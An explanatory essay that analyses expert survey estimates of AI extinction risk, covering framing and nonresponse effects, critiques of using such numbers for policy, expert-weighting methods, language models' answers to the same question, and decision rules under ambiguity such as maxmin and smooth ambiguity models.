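| Medians of the different versions | 5% to 10% | How much the typical answer moved with the wordings AI Impacts tried |
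| Lowest to highest answer, general version | 0% to 100% | The most extreme people who replied |

Grace and colleagues published only the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers, so the ends of that range are estimates. The lower end could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and the upper end from 19% to 24%.

This range, the middle half of the answers, shows how much researchers disagree, not the margin of error. Ten thousand more answers would show more exactly where its ends are but would not narrow it. The margin of error for the mean answer is much narrower, about 15.0% to 17.4%, and it would shrink further if more people replied.

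The medians ranged from 5% to 10% across the versions AI Impacts wrote. A version that used odds, or one that named engineered viruses as the cause, might have had a median outside that range, so these medians don't limit how far wording can move the answers.

Kauk reanalysed the 1,321 responses to the general version and found that they ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. At least 66 people therefore answered zero or very nearly zero, and at least as many answered 70% or more.

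A set from 0% to 100% rules nothing out, and a larger survey is more likely to produce one. Suppose one researcher in 200 would answer 100%. A survey of 149 people, the number who answered the general version in 2022, would have a 53% chance of including at least one of them, and a survey of 1,321 people would have a 99.9% chance. More evidence ought to narrow a range, but the distance between the lowest and highest answers cannot shrink as more people reply.

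### Why the ranges don't mix

The spread in the results comes from disagreement, framing effects and nonresponse. Better evidence about AI might reduce disagreement, clearer questions would reduce framing effects, and a follow-up survey would reduce the uncertainty from nonresponse, but each remedy does little for the other two problems.

Two ranges can even have the same limits and mean different things. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from about 1% to 20%. The median of everyone contacted could also lie anywhere in that range if the selection ratio were as high as three in either direction. The first range describes the spread of respondents' answers, which a more precise survey would not change. The second comes from uncertainty about nonrespondents, so a good follow-up with them might narrow it to a single value.

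Combining the lowest and highest quartiles in the results does not give a cautious range for the probability, because they come from different questions. The lower quartile was about 0.1% when the question set a 100-year deadline, and the upper quartile was about 30% when it named loss of control as the cause. A range of 0.1% to 30% would also leave out the quarter of respondents below the first figure and the quarter above the second.

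Combining sources of spread does make sense if every step concerns the same quantity. Take the share of researchers who would answer 10% or more to an extinction question. Depending on the wording, it was between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents. Now suppose that concerned researchers were at most 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others, or the others at most 1.5 times as likely as them:

- Lowest: odds of 0.412 / 0.588 = 0.70, divided by 1.5, give 0.47, or a share of 32%.
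- Highest: odds of 0.514 / 0.486 = 1.06, multiplied by 1.5, give 1.59, or a share of 61%.

If 1.5 is a fair limit on the bias, between about a third and three fifths of the people contacted would have answered 10% or more. That is a useful limit on the share of people who would give that answer, but it doesn't limit the chance of a catastrophe.

### "At least 5% for all time"

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace infers that the median estimate for all time must be at least the 5% given for the next hundred years. This sets a lower limit on opinion. A footnote extends the inference to all three versions of the question. If some people say at least 5% ever, others say it for the next hundred years, and others say it for one specific route to disaster, the whole group must think the total risk is at least 5%.

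The argument is valid for people with coherent beliefs, who never give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. The loss-of-control answers show that some researchers do not meet this condition. The shares answering 10% or more were 51.4% for loss of control and 47% for AI in general, so if these samples are accurate, at least four researchers in every hundred would give 10% or more to the narrower event and less than 10% to the broader one. The true number could be much higher, because researchers who give 10% or more only to the broader event would offset some of them in the totals.

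Four incoherent respondents in a hundred are probably too few to overturn the conclusion. Grace and colleagues have not published the share who gave at least 5% on the 100-year version. If it was about 58%, as on the five-outcome question, eight in a hundred would have to be incoherent before the median for all time could fall below 5%.

Coherence also doesn't show that the numbers are the right size. If every researcher divided all their answers by a thousand, their beliefs would be just as coherent, and the median would fall from 5% to 0.005%. The "at least" in Grace's argument limits what researchers can coherently believe, given their other beliefs.

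### Is the right number among the answers?

Inferring the probability from expert opinion requires assuming that the right number lies within the experts' range. This is trivially true of the full range, 0% to 100%, but it could be false of the middle half of answers, about 1% to 20%. If the right number is below 1%, about three quarters of respondents answered too high, and if it is above 20%, about three quarters answered too low.

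One reason to accept the assumption is that it seems unlikely for so many well-informed people to err in the same direction. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. This works when the errors are independent. Each answer can be written as

answer = right number + shared error + personal error.

Averaging 1,321 answers nearly removes the personal errors, leaving a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, but it doesn't reduce the error that researchers share. If most of them have absorbed the same films, arguments or optimism about their own field, those influences will bias the average, and the spread of answers doesn't show by how much. If the right number is tiny, personal errors also push the average up, because nobody can answer below 0%.

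Disagreement does show that many of the respondents are wrong, since nearly half of them or more must be off by at least a factor of two, whatever the right number is. If it is 5% or less, the 47% who answered 10% or more were too high by at least that factor. If it is 10% or more, at least half of the respondents were too low by at least that factor. If it lies in between, both the bottom quarter (about 1% or less) and the top quarter (about 20% or more) were off by at least that factor.

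The limits also depend largely on which experts one asks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. The AI experts' median of 3% is outside the superforecasters' range, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is outside the ESPAI range, though ESPAI's question covers more outcomes and has no deadline. In the tournament's other groups, the median was 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% for 15 people who study existential risk in general.

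### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

Insurers justify their estimates by counting past events, such as accidents among similar drivers. No comparable record exists for AI destroying humanity. People have suggested animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

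Scientists can also calculate a risk from a theory they trust, and asteroids are the best example among threats to humanity. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids strike. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Scientists have no such theory for AI, because the unknowns include technical progress and government decisions.

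That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgment, but they argue that success in predicting elections is little evidence of skill in predicting extinction. They also think AI researchers probably lean towards high estimates, because many entered the field believing AI would change the world. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that just present researchers' combined answers.

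Their final, political argument is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a 5% estimate from a survey of researchers is not one. For this reason they don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts, and they set aside reasons why researchers might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions.

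This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, but a weaker argument about what to do. A reader of the essay pointed out that the uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim, made with some confidence, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

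Another reader pointed out that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies and governments do, and ESPAI didn't tell respondents what to assume about this. A researcher who answers 5% because she expects strict regulation would object to her answer being used as an argument against regulation. Kestin and Soares partly dealt with this problem in their Harvard survey by telling respondents to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

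### Grace's answer

In the FAQ, Grace responds to the criticism that researchers have no valid basis for their numbers. She argues, among other things, that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

A survey of opinion can refute the claim that nobody worries about extinction risk, because that claim is about opinion. This holds even if the right probability isn't among the answers. The survey then removes a reason for reassurance, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is.

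Grace also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government is betting on how large a technology's harms will be whether it regulates the technology or lets it spread quickly. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that every policy rests on a guess and still deny that AI researchers guess better about extinction than anyone else. Researchers know a great deal about what AI systems can do, but much of the risk depends on how governments, companies and armies would respond to dangerous systems, which is outside researchers' training. Grace and colleagues say that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

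The two sides disagree less than it seems. Grace calls the answers "rough estimates" and says that the best response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis, not acting on the exact numbers. They still disagree about whether the answers are evidence about the risk at all. The answers are weak evidence. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should explain why most of the respondents, who know the technology, put it at least 50,000 times higher. There may be a good explanation, such as an error the respondents share. Without one, the survey is a reason to be less sure of the low estimate, though it doesn't show that the risk is above 1% or below 20%.

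### Could better forecasters count for more?

If some researchers are better judges than others, giving the better judges' answers more weight might produce a range that is more likely to contain the right number. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method for this, which risk analysts have used on questions from nuclear safety to volcanoes.

Cooke's experts answer two sets of questions. One set contains the unknown quantities that the analyst wants. The other contains test questions to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, and should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should therefore fall into the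 four intervals between these values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert were well calibrated:

score = 1 − F(2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares, sᵢ are the observed shares, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

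Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, and the true answers fall 3, 3, 2 and 2 times, which gives a score of 0.014. If both give equally narrow ranges, the first expert's answers get about 60 times as much weight. Cooke also gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow, so an expert can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges.

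Some ESPAI answers could be used to test how well respondents forecast. Each respondent predicted when AI would manage about four of 39 tasks, some of those dates have already passed, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. An analyst could weight respondents by how accurate their dates have been so far and see whether the extinction figures change. But four questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck. The larger difficulty is that skill at predicting when AI will do tasks such as folding laundry may be unrelated to skill at judging extinction risk.

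Narayanan and Kapoor add that it takes a very large number of forecasts to show that a forecaster overestimates very small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a chance of one in a million. She is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and each error barely worsens her score, so her record looks almost perfect. The number of forecasts needed to expose her grows as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and as 1/ε⁶ under another, the Brier score, where ε is her floor. With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

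Their conclusion that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks goes too far. The numbers are huge because the imagined test includes events of every likelihood. A test made up only of rare events would expose her much sooner. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and her forecasts are right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Rare events with known outcomes are easy to find, but nobody has 300 that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for skill at forecasting them to count as skill at forecasting extinction.

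### What 241 language models answered

In Kauk's study, 241 language models got ESPAI's general question word for word, five times at each setting. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Someone looking for limits might prefer this range because it is far narrower than 0% to 70%.

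But the models probably echo published polls, as Kauk notes, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. In the earlier equation, the models' shared error probably includes the researchers' shared error, so we can't use the models' answers to check the survey or to set a separate limit on the probability. The models released since March 2026 agree even more closely than the older ones, which we would expect if they learned from more of the same text.

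Kauk found one pattern that copying an average doesn't obviously explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. The more expensive models may reason better about the risk, or they may have absorbed more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing this by training models on text without the published estimates and asking them again.

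## What does a cautious decision rule do with a range that depends on the wording?

People usually want limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe because they have a decision to make. An official with a single probability can multiply it by the size of the loss and compare the result with the cost of prevention, but if the official has a range, they also need a rule for turning many probabilities into one choice.

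The best-known cautious rule grew out of another of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is black or red. No single probability explains both choices, because avoiding the second urn each time implies that its chances of black and red are both below one half, but the two chances must add up to one. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

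Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, built a decision rule on this behaviour. Someone betting on the second urn knows too little to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by its worst expected value:

V(f) = min { EUₚ(f) : p in C }

Here C is the set of probabilities, and EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of option f if p is the right probability. The person picks the option with the highest V, hence the name maxmin. If the set for black runs from 40% to 60%, a $100 bet on the second urn is worth $40 for either colour, while the same bet on the first urn is worth $50.

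Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet five conditions acts as if they were following this rule with some set C. One condition, about hedging, is that a mixture of two equally good options must be at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to back in the second urn gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. The set in the theorem comes from the person's own choices, so using survey answers as the set requires a separate argument.

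### A measure that halves the risk

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and an official can halve its probability p by adopting a safety measure that costs 1 unit. The expected loss is 100p without the measure and 50p + 1 with it. The two are equal when p is 2%, so an official who relies on a single probability should adopt the measure if p is higher than that. Every median and mean from the ESPAI extinction questions is well above 2%.

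If the official has a range and uses maxmin, she compares the worst cases of the options. Both losses are largest at the upper end of the range, so she adopts the measure if the upper end is above 2%, whatever the lower end is.

| Range of probabilities | Worst case without the measure | Worst case with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of the ESPAI versions, 5% to 10% | −10 | −6 | Adopt |
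| Middle half of respondents, about 1% to 20% | −20 | −11 | Adopt |
| Lowest to highest answer, 0% to 100% | −100 | −51 | Adopt |
| College graduates' median in odds, 1 in 30 million | −0.000003 | −1.000002 | Reject |

Only the last row changes the choice, and it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's college graduates, not from AI researchers. Those graduates gave a median of 2% when they answered in percentages, which is the point where the official is indifferent. Adding their odds figure to the ESPAI medians would widen the range to run from 1 in 30 million to 10%, but she would still adopt the measure because the upper end would not change.

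How much she would give up depends heavily on the width of the range. She would give up at most 50 times the upper end, which is 5 units for the medians, 10 for the middle half and 50 for the full range. Those 50 units are half of everything at stake, and she would give them up even if only one respondent had answered 100%.

All this assumes that the measure certainly halves the risk. If her set also includes the possibility that it does nothing, the worst case with the measure is as bad as without it, plus the cost, so she rejects it. With an upper end of 20%, she adopts the measure only if she is sure that it cuts the risk by more than a twentieth, from 20% to below 19%. The ESPAI extinction questions don't ask how well any policy would work.

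### The difference the measure makes

The official might instead ask how much better off people would be because of what she did. Doing nothing makes a difference of zero, and the measure makes a difference of

100p − (50p + 1) = 50p − 1.

This is smallest when p is smallest, so the lower end of the range now decides.

| Range of probabilities | Worst-case difference | Choice | Most she would pay |
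|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | +1.5 | Adopt | 2.5 |
| About 1% to 20% | −0.5 | Reject | 0.5 |
| 0% to 100% | −1 | Reject | 0 |
| 1 in 30 million | −1 | Reject | almost 0 |

Two officials can therefore apply maxmin to the same costs and the same range, taken from the middle half of respondents, and make opposite choices. An official who fears the worst total outcome adopts the measure because the risk might be 20%, while an official who fears wasting money rejects it because the risk might be 1%.

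Some critics of the surveys in effect ask for the second approach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which amounts to requiring a positive difference at a lower end near zero. The measure in the example fails that test however high the upper end is.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that someone who wants the world to go well should not judge options in this way. In one of their examples, Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of Ellsberg's two urns to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does the equivalent of saving 10.5. If each thinks her chance of winning on the unknown urn could be as low as 40%, her worst-case expectation there is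 4.2 lives, against 5 on the known urn, so both choose the known urn and save 10 lives between them. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would certainly have saved 10.5, because the ball must be black or red and so exactly one of them would have won.

Each woman avoided uncertainty about her own contribution, and the result was worse for everyone, even though the total was never uncertain. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences don't express pure benevolence, but they do not call them morally wrong. An official who has to justify spending other people's money might have a different kind of reason to care about the difference she makes.

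A second problem, harder for an official to accept, is that the difference depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the measure is already law and she is considering repeal. Repeal saves 1 unit and restores the full risk, so the difference it makes is 1 − 50p. With the range from 1% to 20%, the worst case is 1 − 10 = −9, and she keeps the law. She would therefore refuse either to introduce the measure or to repeal it, on the same evidence. The forum post *Better difference-making views* makes the same general complaint, that these views favour whatever the default is.

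If a cautious decision-maker compares total outcomes, the starting point makes no difference. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues on similar grounds that an altruist who dislikes ambiguity should dislike it in the state of the world, not in their own contribution. Comparing total outcomes seems the better choice for a public body deciding about extinction, and it makes the upper end of the range the important one.

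### Why the ends are the least reliable part

Naming loss of control raised the mean by about three points and the upper quartile by about ten. Someone who multiplies the mean by the loss would pay up to 8.1 units under the general wording and 9.7 under the loss-of-control wording, so the wording changes her choice only for measures that cost between those amounts. Someone who applies maxmin to the middle half of answers would pay up to 10 units under the general wording and 15 under the loss-of-control wording. She would reject a measure costing 12 under the general wording, because her worst-case loss is 20 without it and 22 with it. She would adopt it under the loss-of-control wording, because her worst-case loss is 30 without it and 27 with it.

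The lower end is just as uncertain, because 1% is only an estimate. If it were 3%, the worst-case difference would be +0.5 instead of −0.5, and the official who judges by differences would adopt the measure.

Nonresponse can also move the ends of the range a long way. If people who would answer above the respondents' median of 5% were three times as likely to respond as people who would answer below it, the lower group would be three quarters of all researchers, and the true upper quartile would be 5% instead of 20%. The most the official would pay, judging by total outcomes, would fall from 10 units to 2.5. If an equally strong bias ran the other way, the true lower quartile would be 5%, and the official who judges by differences would change her mind. A ratio of three is more than the evidence on ESPAI supports, but even with that ratio, the measure costing 1 unit passes the test of total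 outcomes.

The full range, from 0% to 100%, is the most fragile. If the highest answer to the general question had been 90%, one more respondent answering 100% would have raised the upper end by ten points but the mean by only 0.06 points. People who give extreme answers are also the most likely to have strong feelings about taking part.

### Rules that use more of the range

Maxmin is, in the words of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate change assessments*, "arguably too cautious", because it ignores everything except the worst case. One alternative, alpha-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

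V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

The weight α measures pessimism, and α = 1 gives maxmin. In the example, the rule amounts to picking one probability between the ends of the range. With a range from 1% to 20% and α = 0.75, an official judging total outcomes acts as if the risk were 15.25%, and one judging differences acts as if it were 5.75%. Both adopt the measure. They disagree only if α is below about 0.05 or above about 0.95, so a small departure from complete pessimism or complete optimism removes the disagreement. The rule still depends on the ends of the range, and surveys cannot determine α, which is a matter of temperament.

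A different approach gives weights to the probabilities themselves. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value an option as

V(f) = Σ μᵢ φ(EUₚᵢ(f)),

where μᵢ is the weight on probability pᵢ, and φ is a curve that describes how much the person dislikes uncertainty about the probability. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ bends downwards, bad expected outcomes count for more. Among their motivating cases is a manager whose experts report different chances that a venture will succeed, and who trusts some of the experts more than others.

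To apply the rule here, put a weight of one quarter on 1%, one half on 5% and one quarter on 20%, which roughly follows the spread of answers to the general version. Take φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, a curve that Klibanoff and colleagues derive for people whose dislike of ambiguity doesn't change with how well off they are. With a = 0.1, a person unsure whether the expected loss is 0 or 10, with equal weight on each, treats this as a certain loss of 6.2 instead of 5. The results for the measure are these:

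- Total outcomes: the expected losses are equivalent to a certain loss of 10.8 without the measure and 5.6 with it.
- Difference made: the three possible values are −0.5, +1.5 and +9, equivalent to a certain gain of 2.3.

The official adopts the measure on both counts. She would reject it on the second count only if a were above about 2.8, which would mean treating the uncertainty between losing 0 and losing 10 as a certain loss of about 9.75. Maxmin is the limit as a grows without bound.

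This rule makes better use of a survey because each respondent has only a small share of the weight. Moving the lowest of the three probabilities from 1% to 0.1% lowers the certain gain from 2.3 to about 2.15. The same change lowers the worst case, which determines the choice under maxmin, from −0.5 to −0.95.

The weights are also the rule's weak point. Someone who can say precisely how much to trust each probability can take a weighted average, which is 7.75% in this example. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, asks why such a person wouldn't just use that number. Bradley and colleagues add that anyone who has trouble forming precise probabilities will probably have just as much trouble forming precise weights. Weighting by the number of respondents avoids that difficulty but assumes that every respondent is equally believable.

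Hill's own proposal uses nested sets of probabilities instead of weights, and the decision maker is more confident in the wider sets. Someone may be fairly sure that a probability lies between 5% and 10% and surer still that it lies between 1% and 20%. The stakes determine which set to use, because more important decisions call for more confidence and therefore a wider set. The decision maker then applies maxmin or a similar rule to that set.

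The three ranges from ESPAI happen to nest, so they can illustrate Hill's approach. In a low-stakes decision, the official uses 5% to 10% and adopts the measure whether she judges it by total outcomes or by differences. With higher stakes she uses 1% to 20%, where the two methods give opposite answers, and with the highest she uses 0% to 100%. Hill's approach therefore helps little with extinction, where the stakes are about as high as they can be, because it calls for the widest range, whose ends are the least informative.

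The approach separates assessing the evidence from choosing how cautious to be, which maxmin combines. Hill argues that experts should rank the sets by confidence, and that policymakers should decide how much confidence a decision requires, because that is a value judgement. Under plain maxmin, nobody can tell whether a person with a narrow set knows more or is just less cautious.

Climate science divides the work in a similar way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its author teams to attach a level of confidence to their probabilities, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its fifth report, for example, the panel found with medium confidence that doubling carbon dioxide was very unlikely (a chance of at most 10%) to warm the planet by more than 6°C. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the teams could also report a wider range at high confidence,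 such as a chance of up to 20%, so that readers facing different stakes could each use the range they need.

The idea is controversial even for climate. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not coherently implement a related proposal, and that trying to might mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025), a reply to a comment on that proposal, defends giving up precision to gain confidence. Extinction risk from AI is a harder case on both of the IPCC's criteria, since there is little direct evidence and little agreement. ESPAI didn't ask respondents how confident they were in their probabilities, so its three ranges nest only by an accident of arithmetic, and the nesting doesn't indicate confidence.

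A last rule gives no answer when the probabilities in the set disagree about which option is better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational only if it is at least as good as the alternative at every probability in the set. Because the test compares the two options at each probability separately, it gives the same result for total outcomes as for differences. The measure passes for the range from 5% to 10% and fails for 1 in 30 million. For the two wider ranges, neither adopting nor rejecting it qualifies, so an official who has to act anyway must use one of the other rules.

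### A rough range or a false point

Defenders of ranges can reply that a single number is worse. A person who quotes 5% has also chosen a wording, but the number doesn't show that choice. An official who relied on a single probability would treat a 5% risk backed by thousands of past cases exactly like one backed by a survey of guesses. Bradley and colleagues think policymakers may reasonably refuse to base a decision on a precise number reached by adding guesses to thin evidence, especially when a lot is at stake.

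The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote, thinks instead that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to abandon expected value, and advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values". *The Case for Strong Longtermism* goes further and calls ambiguity aversion irrational, though it acknowledges that some philosophers defend it.

A traditional argument for Broome's view is that people without precise probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Hill answers that this holds only if a person must be willing to buy and sell each bet at the same price. For example, if an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black ones and at least 20 white ones, someone might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a ball drawn at random is black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. Nobody can exploit her, and the gap between her prices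 doesn't seem irrational.

That argument supports having a range, but not any particular one. The limits in the urn come from facts about the balls, whereas the limits of 5% and 10% come from the versions of a question that AI Impacts happened to write. Adding another version can widen the range of medians but never narrow it. Under maxmin, extra versions can therefore only push an official towards the measure if she judges total outcomes, and only away from it if she judges differences. Suppose AI Impacts added a version that asked for odds and got a median of 1 in 12,000, which would take a shift only a thousandth as strong as the college graduates'. The official who judges by differences would go from adopting the measure to rejecting it, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

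An official can limit the damage by deciding which answers belong in the set before she sees what they imply. Bradley and colleagues point out that she needn't include every opinion consistent with the evidence, only those in which she has some confidence. She might drop the loss-of-control version because its answers are inconsistent with the general ones, or the odds figure because it comes from people with no special knowledge. She can defend either choice as a judgement about evidence, but someone else could reasonably keep the loss-of-control version. If she drops it and both judge total outcomes by the medians, she would pay at most 2.5 units and the other person up to 5, so they would disagree about any measure that costs between those amounts.
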